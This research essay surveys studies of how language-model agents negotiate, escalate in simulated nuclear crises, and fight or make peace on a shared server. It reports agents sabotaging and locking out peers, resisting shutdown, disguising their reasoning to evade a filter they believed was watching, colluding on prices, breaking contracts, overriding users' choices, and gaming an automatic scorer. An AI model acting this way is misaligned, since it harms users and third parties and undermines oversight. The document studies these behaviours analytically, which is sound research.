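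Liang and Xu found a similar advantage when they paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 got 52 percent of the surplus, while GPT-5-mini got 35 percent. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out almost half a round longer than GPT-5-mini. Two equally capable systems could not both have this advantage, because it depends on having a weaker opponent. It also does not always hold between providers, since Qwen3-Max did poorly as a seller.

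### Too stubborn or too agreeable?

Language models in these studies conceded too much or settled too early more often than they refused a good deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having 13 models haggle over a price with a scripted opponent. Because the researchers knew the script, they could calculate the best strategy against it.

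Twelve of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed at least 95 percent of the worthwhile deals but earned only 57 to 77 percent as much as the best strategy. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, closed about half of the deals and earned 22 percent as much as the best strategy. All of the models did worse when the opponent's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when the messages were neutral. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits narrowed its gap to the best strategy by only 1 percent, which again suggests that models have trouble using the information they have.

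An agent that concedes too much on price wastes no surplus, because the other side gains whatever the agent gives up. Both sides lose out when agents accept the first tolerable package and stop looking for a better one, as the five-issue negotiators seem to have done.

A deadlock that looks like stubbornness can also result from a bad offer. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a Qwen model play three representatives, any of whom could veto a plan. Two of the four possible plans benefited everyone, but the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games, compared with about 30 expected from random choice. When the prompt showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the proposer's figure rose to 31. The voters approved every plan that helped all three groups, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed every other plan. The vetoes were therefore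 sensible, and the proposer's bad offers caused the deadlocks.

Some models do bargain too hard. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that withheld help from each other even though they would have lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3, which made the toughest opening offers in the Yale tournament, often wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position" in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. A group of such agents could waste value by treating a shared task as a negotiation.

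Most of these experiments also made agreement attractive. In several, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, and the agents were pursuing goals given in a prompt. A misaligned system with strong goals of its own might be less willing to compromise.

Language models do not always keep the agreements they reach. In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering contracts, models facing a cooperative partner broke their agreements in 16 to 90 percent of runs, often for extra profit and even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to, or giving them incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 3 and 13 percent but lowered their profits. An ideal bargainer might also break an unenforced promise, but its partner would expect this and insist on safeguards before signing, whereas these models often signed contracts that depended on trust.

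## What models believe about a rival in debates and simulated nuclear crises

When a failed negotiation leads to a fight, each side's demands depend on how it expects the fight to go. In most of the negotiations between language models, failure left both sides with nothing, so the models had no contest to predict. Researchers have studied models' beliefs about contests in other settings, mainly debates and simulated nuclear crises.

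### How much optimism a deal can survive

Suppose A puts its chance of winning the 100-unit contest at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at only 0.5. If each side would lose 10 units by fighting, A demands at least 70 and B offers at most 60, so mutual optimism rules out a deal. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

More generally, let V be the value of the prize, and let pA and pB be A's and B's estimates of the chance that A wins. A demands at least pA × V − c(A), and B offers at most pB × V + c(B). Agreement fails when

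(pA − pB) × V > c(A) + c(B).

In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the right side is 20.

Bargainers can both be badly wrong and still agree, because only the gap between their estimates matters. If A's true chance is 0.6 and both sides put it at 0.8, B will give up more than it needs to, but they won't fight. More destructive fights leave more room for error. If each side would lose 20 units by fighting instead of 10, A would accept 60 and B would offer up to 70, so the beliefs that ruled out a deal before would now allow one.

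Different priors alone may produce such a gap. Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the "prior selection problem". When parties have private information, the standard game-theoretic solution assumes that each knows the other's priors, but training systems separately doesn't ensure this. A system that trained mostly against bluffers might dismiss a threat that its rival intends to carry out. The rival, expecting the threat to work, would then escalate. Agreeing on a shared prior is also difficult, since each party gets better terms from a prior that treats its own threats as serious.

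Experience may not remove differences in what observers believe about a rival, because the rival's behaviour often fits several explanations. Suppose one observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival, B, will attack just before a deadline, and another puts the chance at 5 percent. If B would stay quiet until then whether or not it planned to attack, even a hundred quiet turns would give neither observer a reason to change its estimate.

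### Both sides of a debate expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested directly for mutual optimism. They had ten language models hold 60 debates on six policy questions. After writing each of its three speeches (opening, rebuttal and closing), a model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100.

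The researchers also ran three versions of the debates in which models faced copies of themselves. In the first, they told each model only that its opponent was equally capable. In the second, they added that its chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. In the third, each side could see the other's stated confidence.

| Debate | Average confidence after opening | Average confidence after closing | Both sides at 75% or more |
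|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, confidence made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

If two bargainers were each 83 percent sure of winning the 100-unit contest, no settlement would satisfy both unless fighting destroyed about two-thirds of the prize. If each were 57 percent sure, their expected winnings, before subtracting the losses from fighting, would exceed the prize by about 14 units. A fight would destroy 20 units, so a settlement could still satisfy both.

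When different models debate, private information about their own skill might explain some of their confidence, but it can't explain the confidence of models debating copies of themselves. The estimates are partly excusable because each model gave its estimate just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. But an ideal debater would expect the opponent's speech to be of similar quality.

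Human debaters are similarly overconfident on average. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average, though their individual estimates varied far more than the models' did. Models may have picked up some overconfidence from people, but later training seems to add to it. The researchers cite evidence that models are better calibrated (their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right) before developers train them on human ratings. They also cite a 2011 paper's finding that overconfidence can improve competitive performance, so training against rivals might not remove it.

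Prompting models to consider why their opponent could win limited the rise in their average confidence during the debate to 3 points, from 67 to 70 percent, but left most of their initial optimism in place. Telling them that their chance of winning was 50 percent worked better because it gave them the right answer, but rivals in a real conflict would rarely have anyone to tell them the true odds.

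The experiment has some weaknesses as a measure of belief. AI judges disagreed too much to establish who had won, so the researchers could not check whether more confident models won more often. A model's private reasoning also sometimes gave a different probability from its official answer. The ten models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were available by spring 2025. Overconfidence did not vary clearly with model size or benchmark scores, which is weak evidence that greater capability alone would not fix it. The models also had no option to settle, so the debates can't show whether they would have turned down a good deal because they expected to win.

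### Predicting a rival's next move

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested somewhat newer models in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

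In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its rival's statements, and then predicted the rival's next action. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, but the action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides acted at the same time, and each could see a record of the other's last five turns.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. The table compares the models' predictions with their rivals' actions on this scale. A positive bias means a model expected its rivals to be less aggressive than they were.

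| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne considers the predictions generally accurate, but the uneven scale makes them hard to judge. An error of 85 points could mean confusing a diplomatic protest with a full-scale invasion, yet it is smaller than the step from one kind of nuclear strike to the next. Claude's average bias was low, but when it underestimated a rival, it was wrong by 172 points on average.

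Underestimating or overestimating a rival's aggression can lead to conflict. GPT-5.2 tended to expect restraint, which left it unprepared when rivals escalated. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, and a side that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. When one scenario's prompt warned of an imminent attack, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. It reasoned that the rival was hiding its final preparations and that time to act was running out.

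Some mistakes persisted even though the models had evidence against them. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when its actions were mild, but it went further than announced 70 percent of the time when it chose actions between 200 and 500 on the scale. Its rivals did not adjust, although their records showed the pattern. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's "poor self-calibration", while Payne thinks it was deliberate. GPT-5.2 may have assumed that Claude valued consistency as much as GPT-5.2 did, much as the models in job negotiations filled gaps in the evidence with their own priorities.

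An agent can also benefit from a rival's false beliefs. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) quotes Claude reasoning before a sudden escalation that its opponent probably expected restraint and that the move would exploit this. An agent that gains from being misread has little reason to correct the misunderstanding, even when doing so could make a deal possible.

Threats did little to make the two sides' beliefs agree. The rival stepped down on the next turn after only 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 threats and often failed to carry them out, so its rivals learned to discount them. But Claude made only 34 and had about the same success rate. Believing a rival's threats did not ensure peace. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh.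 Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings.

### What changed with a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the prompt set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines.

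The change came from GPT-5.2's greater willingness to escalate. The highest action it typically took rose from 175 on the scale (moving nuclear weapons forward) to about 900 (between a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning). In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it had "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

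Its opponents had taken its earlier restraint as a sign of what it would do at the end. In another game, with one turn left before the deadline, Claude was close to victory and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities, which gained it enough territory to win outright. In one game, Gemini noted that a habit of empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but still predicted a milder move than the one that followed.

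The opponents' mistake resembles Torges's problem, since restraint early in a game is weak evidence of what a player will do in the last few turns. But both sides knew the deadline and the rule for winning, so the opponents could have worked out that a losing player would have little to lose by escalating. An ideal bargainer would have given that incentive more weight than ten turns of restraint.

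Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that deadlines could overcome this reluctance. The experiment cannot confirm this because the games with deadlines also used different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. The danger in these stories may have mattered as much as the time limit.

### Why no model made a concession

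Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The most accommodating action any model took was returning all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

The rules gave models little reason to concede, so this behavior may not be stubbornness. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that conceded therefore lost territory, and its rival did not have to give anything in return. The two sides also had no way to agree to a binding settlement in which both stopped and kept part of the territory. Payne did not specify how much a leader should value peace compared with territory, so nobody can calculate the zone of possible agreement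 or say when an ideal bargainer would have conceded.

However, the rules do not fully explain the result. By Payne's numbers, a symbolic gesture was only 5 points below returning to the start line, so it would have given up very little extra territory. One of the unused actions was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire, which even models willing to pull back all their forces never did.

The prompts may explain more, since a model that refused to concede may have been playing its assigned character well. Leaders were told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. One leader's profile described a cunning politician known for unpredictable behaviour, while the other's stressed a need to project strength.

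The briefings also shaped what models believed about each other. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as given to dramatic gestures and a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne calls this view perceptive, but the briefing on that leader had already used almost the same words. Payne's main answer to this kind of objection is that each model kept its distinctive style when playing either leader. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that a behaviour they all shared, such as never conceding, came from the models.

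Framing can even determine whether a model will make nuclear decisions at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models in the study made such decisions when the researchers presented them as moves in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) therefore varies the framing, for example by adding or omitting a sentence that calls the threat existential.

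Payne's rules also included accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that 46 such accidents occurred and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action both times. If the prediction scores count these altered actions, some of the apparent underestimation is due to chance, since no player could know when an accident would happen.

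### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, with much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This could explain why models did not concede, but it explains their beliefs about rivals less well. A model that took public threats at face value should overestimate its rivals' aggression. Gemini did, but GPT-5.2 underestimated it.

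The closest thing to a replication had a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a border crisis between AI players representing two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

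League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the comparison with Payne's games does not isolate the effect of the goal. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the two factors. If the goal matters most, the peaceful games would offer limited reassurance about misaligned AI, since a misaligned system that fought over resources would have its own goals.

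Researchers could test whether optimism blocks agreement by adapting the Texas lawsuit experiment, in which self-serving bias led people to turn down settlements. Two models would read the same evidence, privately state their chances of winning and then negotiate while legal fees mounted. Telling some pairs the true odds beforehand would show whether correcting their beliefs produced more settlements. If those pairs still failed to agree, the cause would more likely be their bargaining or their ideas of fairness than their confidence. Practice on many lawsuits might correct the models' forecasts of verdicts, but it would not correct their beliefs about how a rival behaves in a crisis that neither has faced before.

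## Claude agents given incompatible tasks on one server

In most experiments on bargaining between language models, the researchers tell each model that it has an opponent and give it a way to make offers or moves. Agents working on a real computer system may get neither, so they have to work out that another agent exists and has an incompatible goal before they can propose a deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such experiment among several on groups of Claude agents.

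### Three instructions for one program

In each run, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine held a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) written in Python. Anthropic told one copy to migrate the backend to the programming language Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each of six models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

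The agents could not all succeed if only one version of the backend was to go into service, but they still had better options than fighting, such as drawing lots or asking the people who had given the instructions. Suppose an agent gains 100 units if its version goes into service. In a fight, each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning but loses 10 units to damaged and repeated work. Fighting is then worth about 23 units to each agent and a fair draw about 33, so a deal could benefit all three.

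The researchers created this conflict and gave the agents administrator rights, which let any agent lock the others out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment can therefore show how such a conflict develops, but not how often one would happen.

Similar conflicts can also arise by accident. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a case that fits this description. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems when a fault placed them in the same workspace, with shared files and a shared usage limit. Many of them shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, even though their instructions did not conflict and one agent could solve its problem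 without stopping another from doing so. Anthropic had found no other such case in its monitoring.

### Mistaking a colleague for a saboteur

All the models in the migration experiment quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own, and their methods became more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised hostile software as something harmless.

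That first assumption went beyond the evidence. A colleague with a different assignment would overwrite an agent's work just as a saboteur would, so the overwriting alone is little evidence of which of them did it. If an agent thought beforehand that a colleague was nine times as likely as a saboteur to be on the server, it should still think so afterwards. An ideal bargainer would have had good reason to leave a message before retaliating.

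Once the agents retaliated, suspicion became more reasonable. An agent that finds its account disabled has real evidence of hostility, even if the agent that disabled it was acting on the same misunderstanding. Using three copies of one model probably made this worse, because all three were likely to make the same mistake. Anthropic found that agents with the same model, tools and information often act alike even when they have many options. In one early experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a shared project.

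Some agents in the maths case also failed to realise that other agents were shutting them down. They decided that an automatic filter was reading their private reasoning and stopping them when it found certain keywords, so they started to disguise their vocabulary, which could not help.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one of the agents gave up and refused to continue. A run counted as a truce only if all three agents agreed to a resolution. Some runs never settled.

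Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

To reach a truce, the agents usually had to realise that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They then apologised in notes attached to their code or in shared files, removed their hostile software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly" by disguising a program.

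Agents can have a high truce rate and still bargain inefficiently. An agent that fights for an hour before making peace counts the same as one that immediately writes to the others, and Anthropic consistently saw fighting. Ideal bargainers would have had little reason to wait, since an agent gained little by hiding which language its user wanted. The negotiators in Liang and Xu's supply-contract study were also slow to reach deals, though they didn't fight.

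### A contest that favoured its proposer

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare how the three versions performed and keep the best one.

In one run, the Rust agent proposed an "objective, verifiable criterion" while reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but still favour Rust, and at one point in its reasoning it warned against being seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up control of the backend.

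Suppose Rust had a 70 percent chance of winning the contest, Go 20 percent and TypeScript 10 percent. With the same costs of fighting as before, the agents could expect these payoffs:

| Way of settling | Rust agent | Go agent | TypeScript agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 23 | 23 | 23 | 70 |
| Fair draw | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100 |
| Performance contest | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The contest wastes nothing, but accepting it would be individually irrational for the Go and TypeScript agents, because they would expect more from fighting. Nash's rule would choose the fair draw, because the three agents are in symmetrical positions. If each agent lost 25 units by fighting instead of 10, fighting would be worth only about 8 to each, and all three would prefer the contest. So whether the losers accepted a bad deal depends partly on how much damage they expected from more fighting.

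The Go and TypeScript agents seem more likely to have cared about something besides their own migration, such as a working server or a fair procedure, than to have misjudged their chances. The agents were copies of one model, so these two presumably knew as much about the languages' speed as the Rust agent did.

The Rust agent's proposal resembles the behaviour of people who favour whichever fairness norm benefits them. A performance contest is defensible because it selects the version that works best, but giving everyone an equal chance is defensible too. People with a self-serving bias usually don't notice it, whereas the Rust agent recognised in its written reasoning that the proposal was self-serving, so this looks more like strategy than bias.

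The losers also kept their word, although they faced the commitment problem that Powell described for lotteries. Nothing bound the Go and TypeScript agents to the result, and an ideal bargainer that cared only about its own migration could have started fighting again after losing. Anthropic calls the contest a "self-negotiated commitment device", but the agreement seems to have held mainly because the agents were willing to honour it.

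By conceding, the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. One user had asked for a Go backend and another for a TypeScript one, and both would get Rust without being consulted. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. A user who mainly wanted a faster program might accept Rust, but one whose staff only know Go could not maintain it. The agents could not know which was the case without asking. In the truces where agents asked for a human to intervene, the users could still decide.

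Anthropic regards this as a general difficulty with autonomy. Developers want agents to make important decisions without supervision, but also to stop and defer to a person when instructions are ambiguous. The agents that held the contest ended their conflict by acting with the same independence that led them to overrule their users.

This is a small-scale example of AI systems bargaining well with each other and leaving humans out, although the goals these agents gave up came only from a prompt.

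### Whether stronger models are better at making peace

The difference between Mythos 5 and the older models suggests that capability helps. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failed because they were repeatedly unable to consider others' goals, which led them to keep escalating in the name of their instructions. If that is right, the older models had a flaw in their reasoning that better models could overcome.

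Two other Anthropic experiments also suggest that newer models are better at using information from others. In one, an agent chose between options such as travel routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice when reports contradicted each other. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

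In the other experiment, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew supported the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups had trouble sharing the facts and giving them enough weight. An agent needs similar skills to correct a false belief about a rival. But the agents in these groups all wanted the right answer, whereas a rival may have a reason to hide what it knows.

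Anthropic nevertheless warns that the ability to resolve conflicts is "not strictly better" in Mythos-class models, which often locked the other agents out before making peace. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force, then undid its actions and agreed to a truce, so a run can count as a truce even if it started with a successful attack. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

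A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access, which it described as "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues. It weighed this harm against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. But these weren't the only two options, since it could also have contacted the other agents. More skilled agents may be more tempted to make this mistake, because an agent that can end a conflict quickly by force has less need to negotiate.

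An agent that cared only about finishing its migration would have kept the others locked out. That some agents reversed their victories therefore suggests a concern for the other agents or their users, which capability alone does not guarantee. The reversals were also possible only because restoring an account is easy. In a crisis like those Payne simulated, a model that struck first could not undo the damage if it later changed course.

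Both readings fit the evidence if an agent needs two things to make peace. It must recognise that it faces a conflict of instructions, which capability probably helps with, and it must prefer a settlement to winning, which depends more on training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives an example of how much training can matter. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic had trained it for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

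Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that newer models sometimes avoid conflict by working on separate files. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but completed few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because the typical agent rarely worked on files that others had written. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Working separately is a sensible way to divide a large project, but it could not have resolved the dispute over the backend, because all three agents needed to replace the same program.

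The 98 percent figure also comes from one scenario in which every agent faced copies of itself. Copies are likely to share ideas about when to apologise and what makes a contest fair, an advantage that Stastny and colleagues' mismatched learning agents lacked. A Mythos 5 agent that removed its defences as a gesture of peace might lose everything to an Opus 4.6 agent that kept fighting. Anthropic expects deployed agents to be more varied than those it tested, and they will not all be Claude models.

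### Fixing prices and failing together

Claude agents cooperated more easily when they could agree on a price. Anthropic had between three and eight of them play a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Each seller paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push the price down to about 10, because any seller who charges more can lose all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival.

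When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still colluded by using the public price listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

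Ideal bargainers might do the same. Suppose four sellers, each with a cost of 10 per unit, split 100 customers equally at a price of 14, so each earns 25 × 4 = 100 per round. A seller who charges 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399 in that round. If the others then cut their prices to 10 for good, that seller earns nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value of the next round's profit relative to this round's. Colluding forever is worth 100/(1 − δ), which is more than 399 when δ is above about 0.75. With n sellers, the threshold is roughly 1 − 1/n, which rises from about 0.67 with three sellers to about 0.88 with eight.

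But the sellers had an easy bargaining problem. Their costs were identical, so the same price suited all of them and an equal split of the market was the obvious arrangement. Sellers with different costs would disagree about the price, because those with lower costs usually do better with a lower one. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a clash between fairness norms. It does show that agents pursuing their own profit can reach a deal at the expense of people outside the negotiation, in this case the buyers.

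In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but their similarity led them all to settle on the same strategy and betray each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Suppose two players get 3 points each for cooperating and 1 each for betraying each other, while a lone betrayer gets 5. If an agent betrays its partner in a certain round to get 5 points, and its copy does the same in that round, both get 1 instead of 3.

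Agents can also waste most of a shared resource without any hostility. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send more requests as long as the others did. A limit could have helped all of them, but only if they could agree on it and keep to it.

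### Cooperation without rivalry

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents had little to bargain over, so their coordination doesn't necessarily show that AI agents can reach agreements with one another on a very large scale.

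OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks in a security test. METR found that these agents "had a common objective", to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. A trick that worked for one agent could work for the others, and sharing it did not make it less useful to the agent that found it. The agents still had to coordinate by finding each other and dividing up the work, but none had to accept a smaller share so that another could have a larger one.

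Even the apparent sacrifices are weak evidence of willingness to compromise. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group, but they sometimes did this when they believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. They then had little left to lose, so their choice was easier than that of a bargainer giving up something it could have kept.

Training agents to work together may not prepare them for that choice. Anderson notes that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Such training could make agents with the same aim more likely to collude, without preparing them for a rival that can succeed only if they fail.

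The Hugging Face agents would have faced a bargaining problem if the scorer could pass only ten of them. An agent that shared a promising trick would then have helped its competitors. The group would have needed a way to choose the ten winners, and the other agents would have needed a reason to keep working for those ten.

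## Agents that can read each other's code

The Claude agents on the shared server fought partly because none of them knew what instructions the others had. More capable systems might avoid such fights by correcting their own flaws, reading each other's code or merging into a single system. These abilities are the strongest reason to think that misaligned AI systems would divide what they want without damaging conflict.

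### Correcting one's own mistakes

An agent that loses surplus through a bias has a reason to remove the bias. Suppose a system reviews its past disputes and finds that it estimated its chances of winning at 80 percent but won only 60 percent of the time. It must have turned down settlements that were better than what it got. Correcting its forecasts would get it more of whatever it wants, so a system with almost any goal would do so if it could.

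Competition pushes in the same direction. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and one grows by 10 percent with every deal while the other grows by only 9 percent because a bias wastes a tenth of its gains. After 100 deals, the first will have about two and a half times as much as the second. But this takes many deals, and a system whose first serious misjudgement leads to a fight for control may have no chance to learn from it.

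An agent that enjoys its rival's losses isn't making a mistake, so better reasoning won't lead it to give up its spite. In the spiteful version of the 100-unit contest, A would accept a share of 52 if it gave up its spite. But A would judge this change by its present values, which subtract half of whatever B gets. By those values, a share of 52 is worth 52 − 24 = 28 and a fight is worth 50 − 15 = 35, so A will want to keep its spite.

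Clifton describes a similar disposition called unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements will fight even if they know everything about each other. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but milder ones also raise the risk of conflict.

### Programs that prove each other's intentions

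Agents without flaws can still fight because they have private information or cannot make credible commitments. Reading each other's code could help with both problems. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

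The standard example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other loses 1. Players who can't see each other's code both defect, because defecting earns an extra point whatever the other does.

A program called CliqueBot solves this by cooperating only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies get 2 points each, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 0. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that this cooperation is brittle, because two versions of CliqueBot that differ in a single character would defect against each other. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, at least in its simplest form, because each would simulate the other simulating it, without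 end.

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". The way the programs work guarantees that

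□B → A and □A → B.

A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof of each statement, so it would make both programs cooperate:

□(A and B) → (A and B).

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. The system can prove this conditional when X is "both FairBots cooperate", so it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program finds such a proof and therefore cooperates.

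The reasoning behind the theorem is short. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and once they find it, they do. So if L is provable, both cooperate. This conclusion is L itself, so the argument has proved L, and both FairBots therefore cooperate.

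A defector cannot exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate too. If the proof system is sound, it cannot prove false statements, so FairBot finds no such proof against a defector and defects as well. FairBot also recognises cooperative programs written in a different style or programming language, because its proofs are about what a program does.

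Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which additionally requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it defects against a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points instead of 2. Programs can therefore cooperate reliably with each other while exploiting those that always cooperate.

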